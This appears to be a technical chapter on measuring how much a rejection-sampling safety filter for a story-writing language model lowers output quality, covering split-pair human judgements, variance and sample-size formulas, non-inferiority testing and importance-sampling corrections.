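The proof requires the filtered system's output to have the same distribution as base-model outputs that pass the filter. Several plausible designs violate this condition. Shlegeris described one in a sample problem for potential recruits. To save time, the system draws outputs in batches of ten until the filter accepts at least one output in a batch, then returns the output in that batch with the lowest injury score. Shlegeris asked whether the difference from ordinary rejection sampling matters.

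How the system chooses among passing outputs can matter a great deal. Suppose the base model continues Mara's story with the sparks sentence half the time and with "She asked him to wait" the other half. Both sentences pass at a threshold of 0.10, so the filter rejects nothing and every pair is a both-pass pair. If the system instead draws batches of two and returns the safer sentence, it returns the sparks sentence only when both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The table shows how often each combination occurs and how it scores if all readers prefer the sparks sentence.

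| Filtered system | Base model | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks | Sparks | 1/8 | ½ |
| Sparks | Wait | 1/8 | 1 |
| Wait | Sparks | 3/8 | 0 |
| Wait | Wait | 3/8 | ½ |

The preference rate is 1/16 + 1/8 + 3/16 = 37.5%, which is a quality cost of 12.5 points. If we scored every pair in which both outputs pass as ½ without looking at the outputs, we would get a quality cost of zero. With batches of ten, the system almost always returns the sentence about waiting, and the quality cost rises to about 25 points.

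The quality cost can be even higher if outputs have many grades of quality. Suppose again that the filter accepts everything, that no two outputs are equally good, and that the safer of two outputs is always the worse one. The system then returns the worst of ten draws. Readers prefer it to the base model's output only if the base model's output is the worst of all eleven, which happens one time in eleven. The preference rate is therefore 9% and the quality cost is 41 points, although the rejection rate is zero, so both the rule and the limit of R/2 fail.

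If the injury score is unrelated to quality among accepted outputs, returning the safest one does not lower average quality, but a developer would need human judgements to know this. A simpler solution is to keep the batches for speed and return either the first accepted output in the batch or an accepted output chosen at random. Both choices restore the distribution of ordinary rejection sampling, so pairs in which both outputs pass again need no judgement.

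Shlegeris also suggested making the filter more cautious after each rejection, because an output that passes after 99 failures may be more likely to be a mistake. This changes the distribution of the later draws. Suppose the base model writes three sentences about Mara equally often: the cut forearm, the sparks and the request to wait. The threshold is 0.10 for the first draw and 0.002 afterwards, so only the request to wait can pass after a rejection. The filtered system then writes the sparks one third of the time and the request to wait two thirds of the time. Suppose also that readers prefer the sparks to the forearm and the forearm to waiting. With independent draws, the filtered system's preference rate in pairs where both outputs pass the first threshold is 41.7%, not 50%. Its true preference rate over all pairs is 38.9%, but the rule of counting those passing pairs as 50% would give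 44.4%.

Reusing the first draw does not fix this case. Every passing output becomes a tie, but the preference rate is then 33.3%, which also differs from Q. The two procedures agree for ordinary rejection sampling because replacements have the same distribution as outputs that passed the first time. For other filters they can disagree, because reusing the draw measures how often the filter improves or worsens an individual user's output, while independent draws compare the two systems' outputs in general. Anyone who publishes a result for such a filter needs to state which procedure they used.

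A filter may also alter outputs that pass, for example by removing a phrase or cutting off the end. The text that the user receives is then no longer something the base model wrote, and treating the pair as a tie hides the effect of the change. If the test reuses the first draw, the correction is to show raters the original and the altered version. Let e be the share of outputs that pass but undergo a change, and v the rate at which readers prefer the changed version, with ties as half. The cost measured this way is

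R(½ - w) + e(½ - v).

Suppose the filter rejects 10% of outputs with a w of 48%, and shortens another 20% with a v of 30%. The rejections lower quality by 0.2 points and the shortening lowers it by 4. A test that scored all passing outputs as ties would measure only the 0.2-point loss.

The rule also fails if a single trained model replaces the loop. Redwood originally planned a second step, training the generator to avoid injuries by itself, because running a generator and a classifier repeatedly is slow. Ziegler and colleagues stayed with rejection sampling but mention such training as an option for a system in production. The trained model might pass the filter nearly every time by writing only cautious, dull sentences. Nearly all pairs would then be both-pass pairs, and nearly all of the loss would be in them. Even a small mismatch in settings has a similar effect. Redwood sampled its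 generator at a temperature of 0.9, where temperature controls how varied the outputs are. If one side of the comparison used a different temperature, the two sides would no longer have the same distribution.

A developer can look for such mistakes without asking anyone to judge quality. For the same prompts, the filtered system's outputs should resemble the passing base-model outputs in length, vocabulary and classifier scores. The comparison has to weight each prompt equally, because prompts with few passing outputs would otherwise have less weight in the base-model sample. In the example with batches of two, the request to wait makes up 75% of the filtered outputs but 50% of the passing base-model outputs, so counting how often it appears in each would reveal the problem.

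## How many comparisons are needed

If a developer can pay for 500 judgements and the filter rejects 30% of outputs, judging ordinary pairs gives a 95% confidence interval for the preference rate of about ±4.4 percentage points, while judging split pairs gives about ±1.3 points. The gap widens quickly for filters that reject less.

### How the error depends on the rejection rate

Assume for now that raters never declare a tie and that every pair comes from a different prompt. Each judged pair then scores 0 or 1. The variance of such a score, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is Q(1 - Q). This is ¼ if Q is 50% and still 0.2475 if Q is 45%, so the average of n independent scores has a variance of about

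1/(4n).

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For 500 pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the interval extends 4.4 points each way.

If raters judge only split pairs, n judgements estimate the split-pair preference rate w, also with a variance of about 1/(4n). But Q = ½ + R(w - ½), so an error of 1 point in w changes Q by only 0.3 points when R is 30%. Multiplying an estimate by R multiplies its variance by R², so the variance of Q is about

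R²/(4n).

Judging only split pairs therefore gives the same precision with a fraction of the judgements, equal to the square of the rejection rate. That fraction is a quarter if the filter rejects half of all outputs, about one eleventh if it rejects 30%, and one hundredth if it rejects 10%.

One factor of R comes from lower variance, and the other from having fewer pairs to judge. If raters judge every pair in a test with N prompts, the variance is 1/(4N). Most of this variance comes from pairs in which both outputs pass, where the scores average ½ but each one is as random as a coin toss. Replacing those scores with exactly ½ removes their randomness and lowers the variance to about R/(4N). Raters then need to judge only the remaining RN pairs.

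The developer has to estimate R as well, by drawing base-model outputs for N prompts and running the filter on them. Errors in this estimate add a second term to the variance:

R²w(1 - w)/n + (w - ½)²R(1 - R)/N.

The second term is usually tiny. With R at 30%, w at 47.7%, 1,500 judgements and 5,000 prompts, it adds less than 0.2% to the variance. It matters when a filter rarely acts but does clear damage when it does. For example, if a filter rejects 1.5% of outputs and has a w of 10%, a test on 5,000 prompts produces about 75 split pairs. The interval then extends 0.17 points either side of the estimate, and most of the variance comes from estimating R. Running the filter on outputs for 100,000 prompts, with the same 75 judgements, reduces this to 0.11 points.

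Ties make the intervals narrower because a tie's score of ½ is closer to the average than 0 or 1 is. If w is near 50% and raters call a share t of the split pairs ties, the variance falls by the same share. The formula without ties is therefore safe for planning.

### The 5,000-prompt test

In Redwood's final quality test, which followed this design, Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers. They trained the baseline on ordinary labelled examples. For each of the other three, they added one more kind of adversarial example (text designed to fool the classifier). Contractors wrote the first kind by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples to make the second, and contractors made the third by rewriting violent sentences with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

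For each classifier, the team took 5,000 prompts and asked contractors to judge only the split pairs. Contractors could answer "Equally Good" or "Equally Bad" only if they couldn't decide.

With a rejection rate of 30%, 5,000 prompts produce about 1,500 split pairs. The formula R²/(4n) then gives a variance of 0.000015 and an interval of ±0.76 points, slightly wider than the published intervals, which range from ±0.67 to ±0.73 points. Reaching the same precision by judging every pair would have taken about 16,700 judgements per classifier.

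A more exact check uses each classifier's own rejection rate, calculated from its published error rates. The baseline rejected 25.5% of the harmless outputs in a separate test set and all but 2 of the 2,447 harmful ones. Since harmful outputs made up 2.4% of the set, it rejected about 27.3% of all outputs. The table gives the same calculation for the other classifiers, with the interval the formula predicts for 5,000 prompts.

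| Training examples | Preference rate | Prompts with no output | Calculated rejection rate | Predicted interval | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.3% | 4 | 27.3% | ±0.72 | ±0.71 |
| With handwritten examples | 49.6% | 3 | 28.8% | ±0.74 | ±0.72 |
| With paraphrases too | 49.2% | 9 | 29.6% | ±0.75 | ±0.73 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites too | 49.4% | 13 | 26.3% | ±0.71 | ±0.67 |

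The predicted and published intervals are in the same order, but every published interval is slightly narrower. Ties in 4% to 11% of the judged pairs would explain the remaining differences, which fits the instruction to use the two "equal" answers sparingly. The calculated rejection rates fall between the 25% and 30% that the two versions of the paper report.

For the baseline, w is about 47.7% if the quality cost is 0.7 points and the rejection rate is 30%, or 47.4% with the calculated rejection rate of 27.3%. The uncertainty is about 2.5 points either way, so the test cannot rule out that readers liked the baseline's rejected and accepted sentences equally well.

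Prompts with no accepted output account for a noticeable part of some of these small quality costs, including about a fifth of the last classifier's 0.6 points. Counting these prompts as losses is reasonable because the system returned nothing, but this part of the quality cost reflects missing outputs rather than worse sentences. A developer could reduce it by allowing more attempts.

### Which rejection rate to use

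Of Redwood's two rejection rates, the formulas need the 30% for single random outputs, not the 50–60% for all outputs proposed during rejection sampling. Q gives every prompt the same weight, and the test compares one base-model output per prompt, so R has to be the average of r(x) over prompts. The rate for all proposed outputs is instead

1 - 1/E[1/a(x)].

A small share of difficult prompts could explain the gap between the two figures. Suppose that 98% of prompts have an acceptance probability of 70%, and the other 2% have an acceptance probability of 2%. The filter then rejects 31% of single outputs. With a limit of 100 attempts, it rejects 56% of the outputs proposed in the loop, and about 13 prompts in 5,000 end with no output. This invented mixture roughly reproduces three of Redwood's published figures, although other mixtures would too. The real prompts did vary a lot. When the team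 estimated acceptance probabilities for its safety results, using 100 draws per prompt, 1/a(x) ranged from 1 to 100.

The published intervals also support using the lower figure. If R were 55%, the formula would predict an interval of ±1.03 points for 5,000 prompts, and ties would have to make up about half of the judged pairs to reduce it to ±0.7.

### Testing against a margin

A developer usually wants to show that a filter does little damage, but failing to find a significant difference doesn't show this. Suppose a filter lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points and raters judge 100 ordinary pairs. The confidence interval extends about 10 points either way, so the test misses the loss more than four times in five. With fewer pairs, it would miss the loss even more often.

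Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, makes the same point about comparisons between models. Lee discards ties and gives the standard formula, by which a 90% chance of detecting a preference that differs from 50% by δ requires about 2.63/δ² judgements at the usual 5% significance level. Lee's data include 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgements each on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. Six of those pairs had a δ of 10 percentage points or less, with a median of 7.2 points, which requires about 500 judgements to detect.

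A filter's quality cost can be much smaller. Detecting Redwood's 0.7-point loss with 90% reliability would take about 54,000 judgements of ordinary pairs. In split pairs, the difference to detect is 2.3 points, so about 4,800 judgements are enough.

Lee also proves that if the differences between two models are spread evenly over many kinds of prompts, no way of dividing the judgements among those prompts does much better than following their natural frequencies. This is consistent with the saving from split pairs, because pairs in which both outputs pass contain no information about the quality cost, and the filter identifies them before anyone reads them.

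A *non-inferiority test* presumes that the filter lowers quality too much unless the data rule that out. The filter passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 2 points, the lower end of the interval for Q must be above 48%. A small or noisy test produces a wide interval, so it tends to fail a good filter instead of passing a bad one.

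Drug trials use this method to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends fixing the margin in the trial protocol and using a two-sided 95% interval. It requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says no single rule can provide it for every case. The agency has since consulted on a replacement for this guidance, the *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*.

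Fixing the margin beforehand prevents anyone from looking at the interval and then choosing a margin that gives the verdict they want. In Redwood's results, for example, the baseline's interval runs from 48.6% to 50.0%, so the baseline would pass with a margin of 1.5 points and fail with a margin of 1.

The team had used 48% as its lower limit when choosing the thresholds, a margin of 2 points below 50%. All four classifiers pass, because the lower ends of their intervals lie between 48.5% and 48.9%. The interval for the classifier trained with paraphrases, 48.5% to 49.9%, excludes 50%, so its outputs were significantly worse than the base model's, though only just, and the loss was within the margin. An ordinary significance test would have counted against this classifier for a loss the team had already decided to accept.

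Because C = R(½ - w), an upper limit on the quality cost sets a lower limit on w. If R is 30%, keeping the quality cost below 2 points requires w to be above 43.3%. If R is 5%, w only has to be above 10%, which a small number of judgements can usually establish.

To plan a test, the developer also has to assume a true quality cost and decide how likely the test should be to succeed if that assumption is right. This probability is the test's *power*. Take a margin of 2 points, a true cost of 0.7 points, a rejection rate of 30% and a power of 80%. The calculation has four steps:

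1. The true preference rate is 49.3%, which is 1.3 points above the limit of 48%.
2. The filter passes if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above 48%. A normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value. The 1.3 points therefore have to cover 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error has to be 0.464 points.
3. Setting R/(4N) equal to the square of 0.00464 gives N of about 3,500 prompts.
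4. About 30% of these produce split pairs, so raters have to make about 1,040 judgements.

If raters judged every pair, they would need about 11,600 judgements. In general, the number of split pairs to judge for 80% power is about

n = 1.96R²/(M - C)²,

where M is the margin and all quantities are fractions, not percentages. The factor of 1.96 is 2.80²/4, and it only happens to match the 1.96 standard errors of the confidence interval.

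The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the assumed quality cost. The next table keeps the margin at 2 points, the rejection rate at 30% and the power at 80%.

| True quality cost | Prompts | Judgements, split pairs only | Judgements, every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,470 | 440 | 4,900 |
| 0.7 points | 3,480 | 1,040 | 11,600 |
| 1 point | 5,890 | 1,770 | 19,600 |
| 1.5 points | 23,500 | 7,060 | 78,500 |

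Redwood's 5,000 prompts were a comfortable number by this standard. With a true cost of 0.7 points, they gave a 92% chance of passing.

A small pilot study is too imprecise to show which row of the table applies. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, and in one example a win rate of 56% in 50 judgements leads to a planned total of 731. But the standard error with 50 judgements is 7 points, so the true win rate could easily be 70%, which needs only 66 judgements to detect, or 50%, which would mean there is no difference to detect. For a filter, a pilot is more useful for estimating R, which needs no raters. The developer can then calculate how many judgements are needed to detect each of several possible quality costs, and decide which to budget for.

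The formula is also unreliable when it gives a very small number of judgements, such as the 29 it gives for a rejection rate of 5% and a true cost of 0.7 points. The normal approximation is poor for samples this small, so a developer should calculate the interval for w from the exact binomial distribution.

### Trigger analysis in online experiments

Companies that run A/B tests on their websites have a similar problem. They show one version of a service to one random group of users and a different version to another. Many changes affect only a few users. For example, improving a search engine's weather results makes no difference to people who never search for the weather, but their behaviour still adds noise to the comparison.

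*Trigger analysis* compares only the users whom the change could have affected, then multiplies the difference by their share of all users. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, write this as

overall effect = effect on triggered users × triggered users / all users.

The formula C = R(½ - w) has the same form, with split pairs in place of triggered users.

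For a fixed number of users, the variance falls roughly in proportion to the trigger rate. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives a 20-fold reduction as a rule of thumb for a 5% trigger rate. Deng and Hu tested a refined version of the method on three experiments at Microsoft's Bing search engine. Where 5.3% of users were triggered, the variance fell to 4.4% of its original value. Where 33% and 65% were triggered, it fell to 21% and 64%. The refined version does better than simple proportion because it also uses data from unaffected searches to predict and remove some of the remaining noise.

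The saving in human judgements is larger because judgements, unlike users, are needed only for the affected cases. Suppose a filter rejects 5% of outputs, and judging 40,000 ordinary pairs would give the required precision. Assigning a score of ½ to every pair in which both outputs pass reduces the variance 20-fold, so 2,000 prompts are enough. Only 5% of these produce split pairs, so raters judge 100 pairs instead of 40,000, a 400-fold reduction.

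A filter test also avoids a problem that often limits trigger analysis. To know whether a change affected a visit, a company has to work out what the other version would have shown. This is expensive for a service with billions of visits a day, so Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, check only a random sample of visits for each product and enter the estimated trigger rates into a regression. In a real experiment at Amazon, this reduced the standard error by 36%. Sampling errors in the trigger rates bias the result, although the bias is inversely proportional to the sample size. Estimating R from a sample of prompts causes no such bias, because R is an average that multiplies a separate estimate of w - ½.

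Deng and Hu also describe the mistake of multiplying an average effect by an average trigger rate, which is easy to repeat with filters. In their example, a change saves 100 milliseconds in one of a first user's two search sessions and 20 milliseconds in one of a second user's ten. Averaged over all of each user's sessions, the savings are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the mean is 26. Multiplying the average saving in affected sessions, 60 milliseconds, by the average trigger rate, 30%, gives only 18, because the user with the higher trigger rate also had the larger saving. An unweighted average of w(x) over prompts gives the wrong quality cost for the same reason.

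Finally, trigger analysis assumes that the change has no effect on the cases it leaves out, and Deng and Hu recommend testing this on the omitted data. For a filter, raters can judge some pairs in which both outputs pass, and the average score should be close to ½. With 200 such judgements, the interval extends about 7 points either way. This is narrow enough to expose a large error, such as the 12.5-point loss from returning the safer of two accepted sentences, but far too wide to confirm a quality cost below 1 point. Measuring the average to within 1 point would take about 9,600 judgements, more than the whole test of split pairs, so to find small errors the developer has to check how the system draws its outputs.

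## Choosing the prompts on which to compare

The developer chooses the prompts, and the filter then determines which pairs need a human judgement. The calculations so far assume that each kind of prompt is as common in the test as in use. If 1% of fan-fiction prompts are fight scenes, a test with 1,000 fan-fiction prompts contains only about ten of them, even though fight scenes may account for much of the quality cost. With importance sampling, the developer can draw fight scenes more often and then correct the estimate for their higher frequency.

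### Importance sampling

Let d(x) be the natural frequency of prompt x, meaning its share of the prompts that matter, and let g(x) be the probability with which the developer draws it for the test. The correction multiplies each result by the weight d(x)/g(x), so a prompt that turns up five times too often counts one fifth as much each time. The average weighted result, summed over all prompts, is

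Σ g(x) × d(x)/g(x) × (result at x) = Σ d(x) × (result at x).

The sampling probabilities cancel and leave the average over natural prompts. This works for any g that gives every relevant prompt some chance of being selected. The choice of g affects only the random error.

Oversampling can make that error larger. Suppose the developer judges 1,000 ordinary pairs and takes half of them from fight scenes. Each fight scene has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other prompt has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 500 judgements on fight scenes make up 1% of the total weight, and the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate widens from ±3.1 to ±4.3 points. Ordinary pairs are about equally noisy on every prompt, so it is best to sample their prompts at natural frequencies. Split pairs are different, because a prompt's rejection probability determines how much a judgement there affects the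 quality cost.

### The best rule for split pairs

Suppose the developer draws a prompt with probability g(x), then draws base-model outputs until one has passed the filter and one has failed. A rater compares the two, and s is the accepted output's score, with ½ for a tie as before. This pair's contribution to the estimated quality cost is

d(x)/g(x) × r(x) × (½ - s),

which averages C. The square of ½ - s is ¼ if the rater has a preference and zero after a tie. If t(x) is the chance of a tie, the average square of the contribution is therefore

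¼ Σ A(x)²/g(x), where A(x) = d(x) r(x) √(1 - t(x)).

The variance is this amount minus C², which doesn't depend on g. To find the best g, treat A(x)/g(x) as a random number that depends on which prompt the developer draws. Its mean is ΣA(x) for every choice of g, and its mean square is ΣA(x)²/g(x). A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, and the two are equal only if the number is always the same. The error is therefore smallest if g(x) is proportional to A(x):

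g(x) ∝ d(x) × r(x) × √(1 - t(x)).

The developer should draw each prompt in proportion to the product of its natural frequency, its rejection probability, and the square root of the chance that raters do not tie. This is a form of *Neyman allocation*, which takes more samples where the results vary more.

If ties are equally common everywhere, the last factor drops out, and the developer can follow the rule without knowing r(x) for any prompt. The developer draws a prompt at its natural frequency, draws one base-model output for it, and keeps the prompt only if the filter rejects the output. Prompt x is drawn and kept with probability d(x)r(x), as the rule requires. The product r(x)d(x)/g(x) then equals R for every pair, so a plain average of the scores estimates w, and C = R(½ - w) as before.

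Suppose the filter rejects 1% of outputs on 90% of prompts and 50% of outputs on the other 10%. The rejection rate R is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. The table compares three methods, assuming no ties and a small quality cost.

| Method | Share of judgements on the prompts with r = 50% | Interval with 1,000 judgements | Judgements needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a prompt only if its output fails | 85% | ±0.18 points | 1,000 |
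| Force a split pair on uniformly drawn prompts | 10% | ±0.49 points | 7,200 |
| Judge every ordinary pair | 10% | ±3.1 points | 287,000 |

Forcing a split pair on every prompt takes about 7 times as many judgements because the variance depends on the average of r(x)² (0.0251) instead of R² (0.0035). Nine in ten judgements go to prompts where the filter hardly acts. Judging every pair takes about 287 times as many judgements (1/R²).

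Forcing split pairs also wastes computing time. At a prompt with a rejection probability of 1%, the base model must write 100 outputs on average to get one that the filter rejects. Over the whole mixture, forcing split pairs takes about 90 outputs per judged pair, compared with 17 for the method that keeps only prompts with a rejected output. The developer must also estimate r(x) for every judged prompt to calculate its weight.

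### Choosing prompts to avoid ties

The factor √(1 - t(x)) suggests that the developer could also save comparisons by using fewer prompts that are likely to produce ties, because a tie gives little information about which system is better. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which prompts would produce ties between two language models. They ranked prompts by the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to their own answers, and sent the pairs with the largest differences to raters first. For two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model, the top fifth of this ranking had about 54% fewer ties than a random selection. The reduction was 22% for two sizes of another model, Dolly. When they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, ranking by the same measure gave slightly more ties than random selection.

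Judging only the top of such a ranking can bias the result, as Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a system wins 40% of comparisons in the fifth of prompts where the outputs differ most and 50% in the rest. Its overall preference rate is 48%, but a test on only the top fifth would give a quality cost of 10 points instead of 2. The ranking also suits a filter test poorly because two outputs that the filter accepts can differ greatly without contributing to the quality cost.

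Even perfect predictions of ties would usually save little. In the example above, suppose raters tie on 10% of split pairs where r is 1% and on 50% where r is 50%. The full rule then needs only 1.3% fewer judgements than keeping every prompt with a rejected output. A large saving requires extreme differences in tie rates. If half of the split pairs never tied and the other half tied 90% of the time, the full rule would save 21%.

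Imperfect predictions can make the estimates worse. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on existing sets of human preferences, revealing only the judgements for the pairs that each sampling method selected. Two language models predicted the chances of a win, a tie and a loss for each pair, and the team used these predictions to calculate how much the human scores should vary. A pair that is certain to tie and a pair with an even chance of a win or a loss both have an average score of ½, but the first has no variance and the second has a variance of ¼.

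The team sorted the pairs into groups by predicted score and gave more labels to groups with a higher predicted variance. Compared with giving each group labels in proportion to its size, this reduced the average squared error by up to 7% in four of eight tests on preference data and increased it by up to 4% in the other four. On a task where people checked whether evidence supported an answer, the change ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores implied near certainty about one group of answers, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

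Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the labels in a pilot to learn where people's judgements varied, but the result was no better than proportional allocation in any of the eight preference tests, and in the worst of them the squared error was 60% higher. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar general result, that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

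*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes a more elaborate method, which labels each item with a probability proportional to a model's expected error on it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adjusts such a rule so that its variance never exceeds that of uniform sampling. But uniform sampling is a weak standard. Liu and colleagues tested an adaptation of the robust method on 19 question-answering systems, and it beat its uniform control for 18 of them but beat proportional sampling within score groups for only four.

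Rarely labelling some prompts also causes a problem for tests that stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) describe in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. If an automatic judge is 99% sure of an outcome, Neyman allocation, the rule with the lowest variance, rarely sends it to a person to check. A label that contradicted the judge would then have an enormous weight, and the test has to allow for this even if it never happens. In the paper's experiments, Neyman allocation required more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. The paper's own method samples each prompt at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

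Keeping every prompt with a rejected output has a similar safeguard. One judgement can change a prompt's contribution to the quality cost by at most r(x)/2 in either direction, and the method samples prompts in proportion to r(x), so every judgement has the same limited influence. If the developer also used predicted ties, a prompt with a predicted tie rate of 99% would be sampled a tenth as often and given ten times the weight. If that prediction were wrong, one rater's judgement could count as much as ten. The sevenfold saving relies on information from the filter, but any further saving from ties would rely on guesses about how people will judge the outputs. Most developers should therefore ignore ties when choosing prompts.

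### Repairing data from the wrong prompts

To solve the second problem from *Redwood Research’s current project*, that of prompts sampled with the wrong weights, the developer can give each judgement a new weight,

weight = intended sampling probability / actual sampling probability,

and estimate the preference rate as the weighted scores divided by the total weight:

Q = Σ weight × score / Σ weight.

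In the earlier example, Q is 35% on fight scenes and 49.8% on everything else. Suppose fight scenes make up half of 1,000 judged pairs but should make up 1%. The filtered system scores 175 points in the 500 fight scenes and 249 in the other 500, so the unweighted preference rate is 42.4%. Weighting the fight scenes by 0.02 and the other pairs by 1.98 changes the rate to (3.5 + 493.0)/1,000 = 49.65%, which gives the correct quality cost of 0.35 percentage points.

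Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of judgements matters because the sample rarely matches the sampling probabilities exactly. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 prompts were fight scenes. The weights would add up to 961, and a filter that tied every comparison would score 48.0% if the developer divided by 1,000, but the correct 50% if the developer divided by 961. This normalisation introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. With it, the developer needs to know the probabilities only up to a constant factor.

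The same weights work for split pairs if the developer drew prompts with the wrong frequencies and kept only those with a rejected output. The judged prompts then occur in proportion to g(x)r(x) instead of d(x)r(x), and r(x) cancels from the ratio of the two. Reweighting the scores gives w. The developer must also calculate R for the intended prompts, which doesn't require raters. If the developer instead forced a split pair at each prompt, r(x) doesn't cancel, and the weight for estimating w is proportional to d(x)r(x)/g(x).

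Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the data. If all scores have about the same variance, a weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of

(Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

judgements. This is the *effective sample size*. It is 510 for the 1,000 judgements above. The opposite mistake is far more expensive. If fight scenes should make up half of the prompts but only ten of the 1,000 are fight scenes, those ten have a weight of 50 each and the effective sample size is 40. The interval for Q then extends about 16 points either way, and new judgements would be a better use of money than further analysis.

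The developer can calculate the final error bars with a *bootstrap*. A computer draws prompts from the data set at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample. Each prompt keeps its weight and all its judgements. The computer then recalculates the whole estimate, including the total weight. It repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results give the interval. If the developer also estimates R from the same data, the bootstrap should include the prompts on which both outputs passed, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty in R.

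Weighting cannot restore prompts that had no chance of selection, because their weight would be d(x)/0. Redwood's classifier training data illustrates how this could happen. To find injuries, Ziegler and colleagues searched stories for telling combinations of words, such as "sliced" together with a weapon and without any food. This was sensible for training, but a quality test that used the same search would omit every story that described a fight in other words.

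Selecting prompts by rank has the same effect. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which studies how to divide the reading of administrative texts between people and language models, points out that a rule such as "read the most uncertain first" gives every text a selection probability of zero or one. Without further assumptions, there is no unbiased estimate for the unread texts. A developer who wants to favour the top fifth of a ranking could judge every prompt in that fifth and a random tenth of the rest, giving each prompt in the random tenth a weight of 10.

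If some prompts are missing, the filter's rejection rate on them limits how much they can add to the overall quality cost. If they make up a share m of all prompts and the filter rejects a share R' of outputs on them, they add at most mR'/2. For example, if a word search missed 60% of prompts and the filter rejects 2% of outputs on them, they add at most 0.6 percentage points. If that is too much for the non-inferiority margin, the developer can collect split pairs from the missing prompts alone and combine the two results.

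To prevent both missing prompts and extreme weights, the developer can draw a tenth of the prompts at their natural frequency and the rest by whatever rule seems best. Then g(x) is at least d(x)/10, so d(x)/g(x) never exceeds 10. Even if the preferred rule was already perfect, this raises the number of judgements needed by at most 11%. Zhou and colleagues also mix in uniform sampling, starting with a quarter of draws and falling to 2.5% by the hundredth draw.

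### Estimating the injuries that remain

Redwood used a related correction to measure safety, that is, how often the filtered system still described an injury. The team had about 100,000 labelled outputs, mostly one per prompt. Simply counting the injuries among the outputs that the filter accepted would have given too little weight to prompts with many rejections. The filtered system keeps sampling until the filter accepts an output, so it answers these prompts as often as any others.

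Suppose that, of the four prompts with acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, only the last ever leads to an injury, in 1% of its accepted outputs. The filtered system's injury rate is then ¼ × 1% = 0.25%. But in a sample with one output per prompt, the last prompt produces only 0.2/2.8, or 7%, of the accepted outputs, so counting injuries among them gives a rate of 0.07%.

Accepted outputs come from prompt x in proportion to d(x)a(x), whereas the intended frequency is d(x). The correct weight is therefore 1/a(x), and the estimated failure rate is

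Σ (1/a(x)) over accepted outputs with an injury / Σ (1/a(x)) over all accepted outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues estimated a(x) for each prompt from 100 further outputs. The baseline classifier's failure rate was about 0.003%, with a bootstrap interval from 0 to 0.007%. The classifier trained on all three kinds of adversarial examples had a failure rate of 0.0022%, but both figures are based on only two missed injuries, so the difference is not meaningful.

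*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* calls the estimator unbiased in its opening summary but slightly biased in a footnote. One reason for the bias is that 100 outputs are too few to estimate very small acceptance probabilities. If a prompt's a(x) is 2%, the correct weight is 50, but one, two or three of the 100 outputs may pass, which gives a weight of 100, 50 or 33. The limit of 100 attempts also changes the correct weight, because the filtered system sometimes gives up on such prompts.

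The error bars are a more serious problem. The weights of the accepted outputs should add up to about the number of prompts, so one more missed injury at a prompt with a weight of 100 would raise the estimate from 0.003% to about 0.1%, far above the top of the published interval. A bootstrap can't account for such a prompt if the sample doesn't contain one, so the team warned that its intervals were probably too narrow. The quality estimate from split pairs is less sensitive to any single judgement because every judgement has the same weight.

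### One pair on many prompts

With a fixed budget of judgements, the developer could collect one pair on each of many prompts or several pairs on each of a few. One pair per prompt is better if a judgement costs the same either way. Let B be the variance of w(x) between prompts and V the average variance of the scores within a prompt. With n prompts and K pairs on each, the variance of the average is

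(B + V/K)/n = (KB + V)/(number of judgements).

Taking more pairs on the same prompt averages out only the noise within that prompt. For a fixed number of judgements, the variance is therefore lowest with one pair per prompt (K = 1), unless the prompts do not differ at all.

Suppose w(x) is 30% on half of the prompts with split pairs and 66% on the other half. B is then 0.032 and V is 0.217. The share of the variance that lies between prompts, called the *intraclass correlation* ρ, is 0.13. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the resulting loss, the *design effect*:

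1 + ρ(K - 1).

With ten pairs on each of 100 prompts, the design effect is 2.2, so 1,000 judgements give about as much precision as 460 independent ones. With 100 pairs on each of ten prompts, the equivalent is about 72.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar example for a test with right and wrong answers, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking the model each question twice reduces the variance of its average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions reduces it by half. Repeating the same questions more times cannot reduce the variance by more than two thirds in total.

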